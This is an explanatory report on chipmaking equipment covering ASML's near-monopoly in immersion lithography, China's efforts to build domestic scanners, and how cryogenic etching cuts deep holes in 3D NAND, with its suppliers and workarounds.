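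The toolmaker also needs a capable fab as a partner. The TSMC director responsible for EUV described ASML and TSMC as "one team". The AI Futures Project argues that China's younger fabs may find it harder to tell whether the scanner or another step caused a bad wafer. Low yields on their most advanced processes also leave them with fewer good wafers to test on. TrendForce (2025) makes a related argument that, for EUV, the global supply chain and data from volume production are bigger barriers than copying the machine.

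Much of this knowledge exists only in engineers' heads. In 2021 CSET asked seven semiconductor experts what mattered most to China's progress in chipmaking equipment. They rated people with technical know-how about as important as investment, blueprints and machines to study, combined. Seven people is a small sample, but members of China's EUV project have since said that their prototype would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees. Patents are a partial substitute. Raaijmakers notes that anyone can learn ASML's solutions from its patents, although a company that simply copied those solutions could not sell its machines internationally.

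ASML had 5,100 suppliers in 2025 and spent €4.7 billion on research and development, according to its *Strategic report*. A competitor needs every critical part at full quality, so one weak supplier can delay the whole machine. Even a scanner built entirely in China from Chinese parts would depend on foreign materials, because Chinese companies hold less than 1 per cent of the immersion resist market, according to Tom's Hardware.

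### How the market shrank to two sellers

American companies such as GCA and Perkin-Elmer led the lithography market until Nikon and Canon overtook them in the 1980s. Nikon supplied the first deep ultraviolet machine for factory research in 1988. ASML, founded in 1984, shipped its own in 1991, bought the last big American maker in 2001 and shipped its first immersion scanner in 2004. Canon worked on immersion but never established itself in that market, and it now sells machines for less demanding layers. When ASML could not make enough of these machines during the Covid pandemic, Canon won large orders from TSMC. Leading fabs will therefore buy from a second supplier, at least for less demanding layers and when ASML cannot meet demand.

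Nikon stayed in immersion but came to depend on one customer. Intel once placed 80 per cent of Nikon's orders for 193 nm machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nikon weaponizes lower prices to break ASML's lithography monopoly*, and then cut its spending. Figures from Nikon (2026), which include refurbished machines, show that it sold four immersion scanners in the year to March 2023, 11 the next year, then three, then none. It had planned to sell three in the year to March 2026 but postponed them, according to Nikon's *Q&A of Financial Results for the 2nd Quarter* (2025), and it forecasts three for the following year.

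ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners in 2024 and 131 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. ASML had 98.7 per cent of the 2024 market and Nikon had 1.3 per cent, according to CSET data cited by the AI Futures Project. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index for those shares is about 9,740, up from about 8,400 in 2021.

Raaijmakers considers Nikon's machines cheaper than ASML's and at least as capable, so price and quality don't explain the gap. The obstacle is that each scanner distorts the image slightly differently, so layers line up best when the machines that print them have been matched to each other. A Nikon scanner in a fab full of ASML machines has to align to layers those machines printed, which van Gerven (2026), in *Nikon aims to win back ArF litho business*, singles out as a tough problem. Each scanner ASML sells therefore makes the next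 one easier to sell, and the sales also fund research. In the year to March 2026, Nikon spent 77.1 billion yen (about €440 million) on research and development for all its products, including cameras, less than a tenth of what ASML spent in 2025.

Nikon's new chief executive, Yasuhiro Ohmura, hopes to win customers back by charging less than ASML, whose advanced immersion machines cost about $82.5 million on average. Nikon plans a new immersion platform for its 2028 fiscal year, designed to work alongside ASML's machines. In May 2026 Nikon told investors that several major chipmakers were making more specific enquiries about its current model. A stronger Nikon would help chipmakers bargain with ASML, but it would not automatically give China another supplier, because Japan controls exports of these scanners.

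### China's attempts

News reports about Chinese scanners often use "mass production" loosely. A prototype prints patterns in a laboratory. A trial machine runs in a fab, where engineers check its wafers against those from proven scanners. A machine in volume production exposes wafers for sale at a known speed and yield. A company can also start building a series of machines before any has passed its trials, as appears to be happening in Shanghai.

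| Machine | Type | First reported | Stage by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMEE SSA600 | Dry, 90 nm class | 2011 | On sale, but fabs seem to make little use of it |
| SMEE SSA800 | Immersion, 28 nm class | 2023 | No confirmed use in a fab |
| Yuliangsheng scanner | Immersion, 28 nm class | 2025 | On trial at SMIC |
| Aishengna scanner | Immersion, 28 nm class | July 2026 | Small series for trials in fabs |
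| Shenzhen prototype | EUV | December 2025 | Prototype that has made no chips |

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) started in 2002 with a state assignment to build a dry 193 nm scanner. SMEE fell well short, and the government began a second push in 2008. Tom's Hardware reports that the resulting SSA600 was in mass production by May 2025, while the AI Futures Project calls its sales negligible. Both could be true if SMEE can build the machine but few fabs want it. A Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that academics had tested the country's scanners but that no chipmaker had dared to switch one on in a fab.

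There is even less evidence for SMEE's immersion scanner, the SSA800. In December 2023 an SMEE shareholder announced online that SMEE had developed a 28 nm machine, but the post quickly disappeared. Raaijmakers thinks SMIC and some research institutes may have received working units, but SMEE's product list still did not include the machine in July 2026. In December 2025 SMEE won a government contract worth about 110 million yuan ($16 million) for a dry scanner that uses 248 nm light. Its specified overlay is 15 nm, six times the overlay error allowed for a scanner making a 7 nm chip.

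SMEE has done better with simple machines for chip packaging, a business it moved into a separate company, AMIES, in 2025. AMIES claimed to have 500 of these machines installed by the end of that year. Industry sources told Raaijmakers that the machines are at least as reliable as those of the American market leader, Veeco. This suggests that SMEE struggles with the demands of advanced scanners, not with manufacturing in general.

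Yuliangsheng, a startup founded in 2022, built the first Chinese immersion scanner with credible evidence of a fab trial. Its parent, SiCarrier, is a toolmaker with close ties to Huawei. *SMIC tests domestically developed immersion tool* (van Gerven, 2025) summarizes a Financial Times report that SMIC had begun testing the machine, which can make 28 nm chips and contains mostly Chinese parts. The newspaper likened it to ASML's NXT:1950i, a model from 2008. Tom's Hardware reported in *China's largest foundry testing first domestic immersion DUV lithography tool* that SMIC hoped to use such scanners on production lines from 2027. The publication doubted that a 28 nm machine could do 7 nm work without a dramatic improvement in overlay.

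On 27 July 2026 The Information reported that an unnamed state-backed company in Shanghai had begun manufacturing immersion scanners. About five machines planned for 2026 would go to chipmakers including SMIC, the contract manufacturer Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. ASML's shares fell 8 per cent. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, cited one anonymous source who identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Two state-owned shareholders set up the company in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) of registered capital. It has no website and shares an address with Yuliangsheng.

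Raaijmakers found it highly unlikely that an unknown company could suddenly build a production-worthy immersion scanner. But Reuters' source said that Aishengna had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, so its engineers may be the people who built the earlier machines. Raaijmakers' doubts about speed and defects are harder to dismiss, because nobody has published throughput or overlay figures. On 28 July, JP Morgan analysts similarly distinguished producing a handful of machines from producing ones that stay accurate, fast and reliable over thousands of wafer runs.

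Reports differ on whether the machines have reached customers. The Information expected deliveries later in 2026, but DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had already delivered the first five. Either way, the machines are still being tested. Some critical parts still come from Japan, and delays at local suppliers are limiting output this year, according to the Ukrainian outlet bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*. It also reports that ASML plans to ship about 130 immersion scanners in 2026 and to expand capacity by 30 per cent in 2027. The roughly 20 machines that Aishengna plans for 2027 would then equal about 12 per cent of ASML's capacity by number of machines, and a smaller share by output. If each exposed 100 wafers an hour, the 20 together would match about six of ASML's fastest.

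In November 2026 SMEE presented a new generation of scanners and said that its models for making chips were moving into volume production and that more than 90 per cent of their key components were Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). These models are probably dry scanners, since Digital Citizen's *Shanghai Aishengna Reportedly Leads China's Push Into Domestic DUV Lithography* describes SMEE as handling older types of light source and Aishengna as handling immersion. The percentage is also a poor measure of SMEE's independence, because the remaining components could include those that are hardest to replace.

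China's EUV programme is further from production. TrendForce (2026) reports that its prototype, completed in early 2025, fills nearly an entire factory floor and can generate EUV light. One Chinese group developing a different light source has reached about 100 watts, while ASML's production machines deliver about 600. The government wants the prototype to make chips by 2028, but people familiar with the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

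### How soon China could catch up

In June 2026 the AI Futures Project forecast that Chinese immersion scanners would reach large-scale 7 nm production in the mid-2030s. It first looked at how long the rest of the industry had taken. Thirty years passed between Nikon's research machine of 1988 and TSMC's first commercial 7 nm chips in 2018, and adding 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032. ASML sold its first deep ultraviolet machine in 1991, 27 years before TSMC's chips, and adding 27 years to SMEE's first sale of such a machine in 2011 gives 2038.

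The forecasters judged Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to be roughly equal to ASML's 2007 scanners. ASML shipped a scanner capable of 7 nm in 2015, and TSMC started commercial 7 nm production in 2018. At the same pace, China would reach those two milestones in 2033 and 2036.

Both calculations rest largely on the history of one company, and they assume that a follower needs as long as the pioneer did. The forecasters list reasons why China might be faster. Its engineers know which approaches worked, can take ASML machines apart and can use AI to write software and improve simulations. Lithography is also among the targets of a state investment fund's latest round, which is worth about $48 billion. Since the end of 2025, China has required fabs adding capacity to buy at least half their equipment from domestic makers, which guarantees customers even for an inferior scanner. In 2025, domestic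 suppliers had more than 40 per cent of the Chinese market for etching and thin-film deposition tools but only 18 per cent of the market for lithography tools, mostly those for older chips and packaging.

Others expect faster progress. The bank UBS thinks China will reach high-volume manufacturing of immersion machines within two to five years, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic deep ultraviolet machines by 2030. UBS's prediction is partly compatible with the AI Futures Project's, because a factory making 28 nm scanners could fulfill the first without fulfilling the second. The June forecast already allowed for Yuliangsheng's target of mass production in 2027, so the news about Aishengna a month later gives little reason to change it. Even so, China may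 reach 7 nm before the mid-2030s, since ASML never had customers who risked losing access to every better machine.

A domestic scanner limited to 28 nm would still be useful to China, because SMIC and Hua Hong make many chips that need nothing finer. If they made those chips on domestic machines, SMIC could reserve more of its ASML scanners for 7 nm.

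## How cryogenic etching cuts deep, narrow holes

According to SemiAnalysis, 3D NAND makers have shifted their effort almost entirely from lithography to deposition and etching, because they add storage mainly by stacking more layers rather than printing finer features. A deposition machine first lays down hundreds of alternating films of silicon oxide and silicon nitride. An etcher then cuts billions of round holes through the stack, and the chipmaker lines each hole with materials that store charge and carry current, turning it into a vertical string of memory cells.

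An executive at the American toolmaker Lam Research told Semiconductor Digest that a hole through 128 layers might be about 100 nm wide and 5 to 6 micrometres (µm) deep. A micrometre is 1,000 nm, so the aspect ratio, or depth divided by width, is 50 to 60. The most advanced holes now have ratios approaching 70, and the industry is working towards 100, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Cryogenic Etch*.

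### How plasma etching works

The wafer sits on a cooled plate, the chuck, inside a vacuum chamber containing a little gas. A high-frequency electric field knocks electrons off some gas molecules and breaks others apart. This creates a plasma, a mixture of electrons, positively charged ions and neutral particles. Some of the neutral particles are radicals, fragments with an unpaired electron that react readily with a surface. A second, lower-frequency field pulls the ions down onto the wafer. *Low-temperature etching of silicon oxide and silicon nitride with hydrogen fluoride* (Lill, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments at Lam in which the ions arrived with 5,000 to 6,000 electronvolts of energy, about a thousand times the energy needed to break a chemical bond.

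An electric field drives ions almost straight down, so they hit the floor of a hole hard and only graze its walls. Uncharged particles, which the field does not steer, drift in from all directions. They stick to the floor and weaken its chemical bonds, and the ions supply the energy to finish the reaction, whose products leave as gas. Ions alone are much less effective. In *Reaction mechanism for HF based cryogenic plasma etching of SiO2*, Yook, Lee and colleagues (2026) cite measurements showing that even at 5,000 electronvolts, an argon ion knocks out only two or three units of silicon oxide. They estimate that the chemistry at least doubles or triples that number.

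Some neutrals and stray ions also attack the hole's walls, so the walls need protection. Conventional oxide etching uses fluorocarbon gases. Their fragments supply fluorine for the reaction and leave a polymer film a little like Teflon. Ions keep clearing this film from the floor but mostly miss the walls, so it stays there.

Lill, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *Dry etching in the presence of physisorption of neutrals at lower temperatures*, give a formula for the etch rate R when ions and neutrals work together perfectly. It can be rearranged as:

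1/R = 1/R_ion + 1/R_neutral

R_ion is what the etch rate would be if neutrals always covered the floor of the hole, and R_neutral is what it would be if there were always enough ions. R_neutral depends on how many neutrals reach the floor and how likely each one is to stick. Suppose both rates are 600 nm per minute while the hole is shallow, which gives an overall rate of 300. If only a tenth as many neutrals reach the floor once the hole is deeper, and R_ion stays at 600, R_neutral falls to 60 and the overall rate to 55. Doubling R_ion would then raise the overall rate only to 57.

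### Why deep holes are difficult

The gas in the chamber is so thin that molecules inside a hole hit the walls far more often than they hit each other. Each bounce is about as likely to send a molecule up as down. Yook and colleagues cite a calculation that only 1.3 per cent of neutrals reach the bottom of a hole 100 times as deep as it is wide, even if none stick to the walls. *Beam experiments for reactive ion etching of silicon (Si)-based materials* (2026) gives a figure of about 1 per cent and states that reactive ions dominate the etching in such holes.

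The reaction products have to escape by the same route. In a hole with an aspect ratio of 40 or 50, a molecule from the floor hits the walls hundreds of times before it gets out. With even a 1 per cent chance of sticking at each bounce, it would probably never leave.

The shortage of neutrals severely limits conventional fluorocarbon etching. Lill and colleagues' 2024 paper reports that slow neutrals contribute almost nothing beyond an aspect ratio of about 10. Adding more fluorocarbon gas doesn't solve the problem, because polymer builds up near the top and clogs the hole. Stronger ion bombardment helps ions reach the floor, but it also wears away the mask that protects the rest of the stack. The carbon masks in the Lam experiments were 2.5 to 4 µm thick, and ions had to pass through their openings before reaching the stack.

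Slow etching also distorts the hole. The upper walls may be exposed to the plasma for an hour or more, and if their protective polymer film is too thin, they bulge outwards. This fault is called bowing, and a badly bowed hole may run into its neighbour. If the film is too thick, the hole tapers towards the bottom, which gives the cells there different electrical properties from those at the top. An uneven film can make a round hole lopsided, and electric charge on the walls can deflect the ions so that the hole twists away from the vertical.

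Tae Won Kim of Lam told Semiconductor Engineering that a hole 100 nm wide and 10 µm deep can deviate from its intended profile by only 10 nm. That is 10 per cent of the width, which is a better guide to whether the memory cells will match than Kim's comparison, 0.1 per cent of the depth. An etch recipe has more than 30 adjustable settings, including temperature, power and gas flows. Engineers at the memory maker Macronix used a machine-learning model, tuned on data from 25 wafers, to adjust 33 settings and make the holes less distorted.

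### What cooling changes

Radicals can form strong chemical bonds with a warm surface, but most whole gas molecules soon leave it. On a cold surface, weak electrical attraction holds these molecules in place for longer, an effect called physisorption. In a typical etching plasma, radicals are only a tenth to a hundredth as common as other neutrals, according to Lill and colleagues' 2023 review. Cooling therefore lets the process use a much larger supply of reactant. The molecules don't react much by themselves at these temperatures, but ions hitting the floor of the hole give them enough energy to react.

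A small drop in temperature can keep molecules on the surface much longer, because the rate at which they leave depends exponentially on temperature. Cooling the surface from 30 °C to −70 °C makes a molecule with a binding energy of 0.3 electronvolts stay nearly 300 times as long.

Cold can help etch a deep hole even though stickier walls catch more molecules before they reach the floor. Yook and colleagues simulated hydrogen fluoride (HF) entering a trench with an aspect ratio of 30. When every molecule stuck on contact, HF reached the floor at 1/29 of the rate it did when only one in a thousand stuck. Yet it covered 84 per cent of the floor, compared with 10 per cent, because the molecules that arrived stayed there. The etch rate depends more on this coverage than on the number of arrivals.

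Cooling also changes which gases work best. Fluorocarbon fragments stick so well to cold walls that the polymer they form can block the hole, so low-temperature processes use gases with little or no carbon and rely on HF to etch. Earlier processes made HF inside the chamber from hydrogen and a fluorine-containing gas, such as nitrogen trifluoride or carbon tetrafluoride. *A study on the Low-Temperature etching mechanism of ONO layer components* confirmed that adding hydrogen to a nitrogen trifluoride plasma produces more HF. Newer processes feed HF into the chamber directly.

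On silicon oxide, the overall reaction is:

SiO₂ + 4HF → SiF₄ + 2H₂O

The silicon leaves as silicon tetrafluoride gas, and the oxygen leaves as water. Some of the water sticks to the floor of the hole, where it helps HF break the bonds between silicon and oxygen. Water produced near the bottom of a deep hole escapes slowly, so the reaction makes its own catalyst where neutrals from the plasma are scarcest. This is probably one reason why cold etching slows down less with depth. In Yook and colleagues' simulation, the etch rate halved by an aspect ratio of about 11 at 30 °C and about 31 at −70 °C.

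Silicon nitride behaves differently because HF turns its surface into a salt, ammonium fluorosilicate, which slows further etching until ions break it up. The salt can protect the hole's walls, but more of it also builds up on the floor when the wafer is cold. When Lill and colleagues cooled a wafer from 28 °C to −15.5 °C in their 2024 experiments, oxide etched 36 per cent faster and nitride 15 per cent slower. A hole in a memory chip passes through hundreds of layers of both materials, so the coldest setting does not always etch it fastest.

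Small amounts of other gases help balance the etch rates of oxide and nitride. Adding phosphorus trifluoride to HF quadrupled the oxide etch rate but raised the nitride rate by only a fifth. Short bursts of water plasma sped up nitride etching by a factor of 2.4 and oxide etching by 1.3. Alternating bursts of HF and water plasma made holes in the full stack 1.5 times as deep as HF alone did.

In measurements by the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron, oxide etched faster as the chuck cooled to about −70 °C, but much more slowly below that. Yook and colleagues attribute the slowdown to water condensing into a layer so thick that ions lose their energy before reaching the oxide.

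The temperature that etches fastest may not produce the best-shaped holes. In the same simulations, holes etched through a 100 nm mask opening bulged to 180 nm at 30 °C, 166 nm at −70 °C and 158 nm at −30 °C. Adding more of a polymer-forming fragment at −70 °C reduced the bulge to 138 nm but slowed the etch from 267 to 234 nm per minute, so even cold etching of oxide benefits from some polymer. The simulated holes were still far outside the 10 nm tolerance, but they were in pure oxide, without the salt that helps protect the walls of a real memory stack.

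### What is still disputed

Researchers agree that cold HF processes etch faster, but not on how much each effect contributes. Lill and colleagues suggested in a 2023 review that physisorbed molecules diffuse along the walls to the floor of the hole, which would partly make up for the shortage of neutrals. Yook and colleagues found that this surface diffusion made little difference. But their model left out molecules spontaneously leaving the surface, which frees sites for others to move into, so it probably underestimates the effect.

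HF and water on the walls may also reduce the build-up of electric charge, so more ions reach the bottom of the hole. Tomura, a Tokyo Electron researcher, also credited a gas whose light molecules travel more easily down the hole, in the talk *State-of-the-art plasma etch process and technologies for high aspect ratio pattern*. These explanations are compatible, but nobody has measured all of them separately inside a hole 100 nm wide.

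The chemistry is uncertain too. Lill and colleagues' 2024 paper leaves open whether water on the surface acts as a liquid film or as separate molecules. It also leaves open whether phosphorus trifluoride is a catalyst, as Tokyo Electron says, or just an extra source of fluorine.

Yook and colleagues' model reproduces Tokyo Electron's curve of etch rate against temperature well, but they adjusted the model to fit those measurements. The match shows that their mechanism is plausible but does not rule out others. Samsung, which makes 3D NAND, funded the study.

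It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the cold itself. In the Lam experiments, switching from hydrogen and nitrogen trifluoride to HF with a little phosphorus trifluoride doubled the etch rate while the chuck stayed at −20 °C. Ion bombardment heated the wafer's surface to about 10 °C, so the process was "cryogenic" only in the loose sense engineers use. Liquid nitrogen, by comparison, boils at −196 °C. Any rule that defines these machines by temperature therefore has to specify whether that is the temperature of the chuck or the wafer.

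### How much time it saves

In June 2023 Tokyo Electron announced that it had etched holes 10 µm deep in 33 minutes, an average of 303 nm per minute, for memory with more than 400 layers (press release reproduced in TechPowerUp, *Tokyo Electron Develops Memory Channel Hole Etching for 400+ Layer 3D NAND*, 2023). Lill and colleagues' 2024 paper reports that the process reaches up to 350 nm per minute at a chuck temperature of −60 °C.

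The table compares this result with the Lam experiments and the simulation. The rates are averages over holes of different depths, so they can't be used to rank the machines.

| Source | Material | Main gases | Chuck temperature | Depth reached | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lill and colleagues, earlier recipe | Oxide and nitride stack | Nitrogen trifluoride, hydrogen | −20 °C | 1.5 µm | 310 nm/min |
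| Lill and colleagues, newer recipe | Oxide and nitride stack | HF, phosphorus trifluoride | −20 °C | 3.2 µm | 640 nm/min |
| Tokyo Electron | Oxide and nitride stack | HF-based | −60 °C | 10 µm | 303 nm/min |
| Yook and colleagues, simulated | Oxide | Carbon tetrafluoride, hydrogen, argon | −70 °C | 3.0 µm | 295 nm/min |
| Yook and colleagues, simulated | Oxide | Carbon tetrafluoride, hydrogen, argon | 30 °C | 0.8 µm | 83 nm/min |

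Every process slows as the hole deepens, so a 10 µm hole takes longer than the 16 minutes it would need at a steady 640 nm per minute. In one of the simulations at −70 °C, the rate fell from about 450 nm per minute at an aspect ratio of 20 to about 120 nm per minute at 52. The simulated gain from cooling, a factor of 3.6, probably also overstates the advantage over conventional machines, because the warm simulation used the same gases as the cold one, while a conventional machine would use fluorocarbons that suit a warm wafer.

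Tokyo Electron's own comparison is more modest. Yole Group's *Tokyo Electron takes aim at NAND etching leader Lam Research* reports the company's claim that its method is 2.5 times faster. For a hole 10 µm deep and 100 nm wide, which has an aspect ratio of 100, the two times would be:

- **Cryogenic:** 33 minutes, at 303 nm per minute.
- **Conventional:** 33 × 2.5 = 82.5 minutes, at 121 nm per minute.

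A chamber etches one wafer at a time. If loading and cleaning add five minutes per wafer and the chamber runs nonstop for a 30-day month, it can process about 1,137 wafers with the cryogenic method or 494 with the conventional one. A fab etching 100,000 wafers a month would then need 88 cryogenic chambers or 203 conventional ones. Maintenance would raise both chamber counts. If the chip has two sections of this depth, each wafer needs the etch twice and both counts double.

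This calculation assumes that a conventional chamber could finish the hole given enough time. Kihara and colleagues at Tokyo Electron (2023) wrote that etching to 10 µm "is not practical with conventional etching technology". They had a new product to promote, but their claim has a physical basis, since a longer etch wears away more of the mask and gives the walls more time to bow. A fab without cryogenic etchers can make up some of the difference with more chambers at moderate depths, but extra chambers may not help at all at an aspect ratio of 100.

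The alternative is to build the stack in shorter sections, called tiers, and etch each one separately. Kihara and colleagues estimated that memory with more than 400 layers, built in two tiers, would need holes at least 8 µm deep. This fits the present spacing of about 40 nm per layer, at which 400 layers would be 16 µm tall, or 8 µm per tier. Four tiers would cut the depth of each hole to 4 µm, but the fab would have to repeat more steps and align each tier's holes with those below.

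Both toolmakers also advertise lower emissions. Tokyo Electron says its process has an 84 per cent smaller carbon footprint, mainly because HF replaces fluorocarbons that are strong greenhouse gases. TechPowerUp reports that the comparison is with "previous technologies", while Semiconductor Engineering reports that it is with the first generation of cryogenic etching, so it is unclear how much of the reduction comes from cooling. Lam claims that its latest process, Cryo 3.0, uses 40 per cent less energy per wafer and produces up to 90 per cent lower emissions than conventional etching, according to the industry association SEMI. All these figures come from the toolmakers, and the emissions savings are weak evidence of whether a chipmaker could manage without the machines.

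Chipmakers already use cryogenic etching in their factories. Lam introduced Cryo 3.0 in July 2024 and has since told Semiconductor Engineering that it has 1,000 cryogenic chambers in 3D NAND factories. In May 2024, SK Hynix was sending test wafers to Tokyo Electron to try its −70 °C machine, according to TrendForce (2024). Tokyo Electron planned to begin shipping the machine in 2025, as Roh (2024) reported in *Tokyo Electron to ship new etching equipment aimed at NAND in 2025*.

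### Which chips need it

Cryogenic etching is used mainly for 3D NAND. Besides the memory holes, manufacturers etch long slits that separate blocks of cells, and contact holes that connect the layers to the wiring. Today's DRAM also has deep, narrow holes for its capacitors, so low-temperature etching could be useful there, but it doesn't have hundreds of layers to cut through. That would change with 3D DRAM, a planned design that stacks the cells vertically. *Beam experiments for reactive ion etching of silicon (Si)-based materials* describes high-aspect-ratio etching as a key technology for the transition to 3D DRAM. Logic chips have no comparable holes.

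A NAND memory hole passes through films of oxide and nitride on top of the wafer. The through-silicon vias (TSVs) that connect the dies in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) pass through the silicon itself and are much wider, typically several micrometres across and tens of micrometres deep, with an aspect ratio of around 10. Press accounts sometimes confuse the two. Asia Times, for example, wrote that both TSV and cryogenic etching drill "through the silicon wafer".

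Fluorine attacks silicon readily, so tools that etch through-silicon vias (TSVs) don't need the very energetic ions that oxide requires. They commonly use the Bosch process, which works near room temperature and switches every few seconds between sulphur hexafluoride, which cuts the silicon, and a fluorocarbon, which coats the walls. The original MATCH Act listed "cryogenic etch equipment" separately from tools for TSV deposition and etching.

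The confusion has some historical basis, because cryogenic etching began with silicon. In 1988 Tachi and colleagues used a sulphur hexafluoride plasma to cut straight-walled features in silicon at −100 to −130 °C. Later experiments showed that the walls also needed a film containing oxygen to stop fluorine from etching sideways. In principle this method could make TSVs. But the machines that Lam and Tokyo Electron sell for 3D NAND use different gases and much stronger ion bombardment to cut insulating films.

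AI accelerators contain HBM but no 3D NAND, so chipmakers need TSV etchers, but not cryogenic etchers, to make them. A shortage of cryogenic etchers would affect AI mainly by limiting the supply of storage drives for data centres. If DRAM makers adopt 3D DRAM and use it in HBM, they could also need cryogenic etchers to make the memory beside the processor.

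## Who sells cryogenic etch tools, and what can replace them

Until recently, Lam Research sold all the machines that cut the main memory holes in 3D NAND. Yole Group put Lam's share of that market at 100 per cent in about 2023, and The Elec (2024), a South Korean trade publication, still described Lam as the only maker. Lam's *The Future of Flash Memory is Cooler than you Think* dates the company's first production-proven cryogenic tools to 2019 and reports that customers have processed more than five million wafers on them.

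Lam's challenger is Tokyo Electron, which said in the *Tokyo Electron Interview Report* (2026), written by ENVALITH at the company's request, that it had previously held none of the market for etching these holes. It said it would introduce its cryogenic machine from 2026, about three years after announcing the process. Samsung had been testing the machine since 2023, according to The Elec, and was considering it for chips beyond its tenth generation of NAND. Lam reportedly feared losing 10 to 15 per cent of the market. If Tokyo Electron took 15 per cent, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index would fall from 10,000 to 7,450, still more than four times the level that US agencies call highly concentrated. A price war is also unlikely, since Tokyo Electron told ENVALITH that it prices every new product to earn more than its existing ones.

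### The parts that are hard to make

A cryogenic etcher is a plasma etcher with several parts that operate well beyond their usual limits. The electrostatic chuck holds the wafer flat with an electric charge and carries away the heat that the ions deliver. It is usually a ceramic plate bonded to a metal base, and the two materials shrink by different amounts when cooled. Cooling a chuck for a 300 mm wafer by 90 °C would move the rim of an aluminium base inwards about 0.2 mm further than the rim of the ceramic. The bond has to absorb that difference without cracking, and the chuck has to stay evenly cold, because the wafer etches at a different speed over a warm patch.

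The chiller has to remove the heat at the working temperature. Even a perfect refrigerator needs 0.44 watts for every watt of heat it moves from −70 °C to a room at 20 °C, but only 0.16 watts if it starts from −20 °C. The generator that pulls the ions down has to deliver high power in short, repeatable pulses. The pauses between pulses give reaction products time to escape from the hole.

Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), a Shanghai toolmaker, has worked on the same parts. In September 2025 it announced the Primo UD-RIE, an etcher for very deep holes. According to AMEC's stock exchange filing, *关于自愿披露公司发布新产品的公告* (2025), the machine pulls ions down with a lower frequency and more power than its predecessor, and its new chuck can switch temperature and better resists electrical arcing. A year later AMEC launched the Primo XD-RIE, which adds low-temperature etching and a chuck built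 to withstand the cold, according to Electronics For You's *Six Semiconductor Tools Target Advanced Chipmaking*.

### Etching more slowly, or in more decks

A chipmaker without cryogenic etchers can run conventional ones for longer, but only to a limited depth. *NAND Flash Monopoly Broken?* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) puts the limit for the machines then in use at 6 to 7 µm. Lam's cryogenic tools were already in factories by then, so the limit for conventional machines alone may be lower.

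Within the limit, a fab using conventional tools instead of cryogenic ones would mostly pay for extra machines. If Tokyo Electron's process is 2.5 times as fast, as the company claims, the fab would need up to 2.5 times as many conventional chambers. Chinese tools can cost 20 to 30 per cent less than comparable foreign ones, a TechInsights analyst told Reuters in a report carried by The Standard (2026). If a conventional Chinese chamber were that much cheaper than a cryogenic one, 2.5 times as many would still cost 1.75 to 2 times as much, before floor space and power.

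Beyond the limit, the chipmaker has to split the memory into more tiers, also called decks, which is already normal practice. Patel and colleagues describe a 238-layer chip from SK Hynix with two decks of 119 layers, and a 192-layer chip from its subsidiary Solidigm with four decks of 48.

For 400 layers, two decks would need holes 8 µm deep, which is probably beyond conventional etching, but three decks would need holes only 5.3 µm deep. A fab using conventional etching would therefore need one extra deck at this height. For that deck, it has to deposit and expose another mask, etch and clean the holes, and align them with the ones below. If a hole 100 nm wide lands 15 nm off centre, the opening at the join narrows to 85 nm, and the films that form the memory cells have to pass through it.

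The penalty grows as chips get taller. At about 40 nm per layer, a 1,000-layer chip would be 40 µm tall. It would need four decks if the holes were 10 µm deep, but six or seven if they were 6 to 7 µm deep. If each extra deck ruined 2 per cent of the chips (an invented figure), a manufacturer using seven decks instead of four would lose about 6 per cent of its output. A subsidized manufacturer could bear that handicap.

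In early 2025, TechInsights found a 294-layer chip from Yangtze Memory Technologies Co (YMTC), China's main maker of 3D NAND, in a consumer drive. With the layers split into two decks, each deck needs holes about 6 µm deep, so YMTC could have made the chip without the newest cryogenic machines. It may still have relied on Lam's etchers, since it had bought American etchers before US controls cut it off in 2022.

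### Wafer bonding

YMTC is also known for Xtacking, a design in which it makes the memory cells and their control circuits on separate wafers, then joins the wafers face to face. Other chipmakers used to put the circuits beside the cells or underneath them, where they had to withstand the harsh processing of the stack above. Patel and colleagues credit YMTC with leading the industry in wafer bonding, starting with its 64-layer chips. Bonding requires a second wafer and very accurate alignment, but the fab can process both wafers at the same time, which saves weeks.

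This kind of bonding increases the amount of data stored per square millimetre, so a chipmaker needs fewer layers to compete, although bonding itself does not make the holes shallower. Kioxia and Sandisk planned to adopt it with their 218-layer generation. Shilov (2026), in *Kioxia and Sandisk sample world's densest 3D NAND*, reported that their newer 332-layer memory stores over 29 gigabits per square millimetre, a higher density than Samsung's 400-layer memory. A chipmaker with shallower holes would therefore be less far behind than its layer count suggests.

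Manufacturers can also raise density by storing more bits in each cell, but this is less promising. In one generation of Samsung's memory, the version with four bits per cell was 40 per cent denser than the version with three. Patel and colleagues found that the gain was only 20 per cent two generations later.

A chipmaker could also bond two wafers of memory cells, each with half the layers. That would halve the depth etched in each wafer, but the fab would have to process twice as many memory wafers. The chipmaker might also replace its dependence on etch tools with dependence on bonding machines, since Tokyo Electron sells those too and expects NAND makers to buy more of them.

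### Chinese etchers

AMEC is the strongest Chinese candidate to replace Lam. It ranks fourth globally in etching, according to *中微攻蝕刻設備 大突破* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The top three, Lam, Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials, together hold 85 to 90 per cent of the market, according to the article, which also says TSMC uses AMEC machines on its 5 nm and 3 nm production lines. AMEC earned 9.8 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) from etchers in 2025, according to IT之家's *中微公司 Primo Domingo 全球首台付运，面向 GAA 与 3D DRAM 高选择性刻蚀* (2026).

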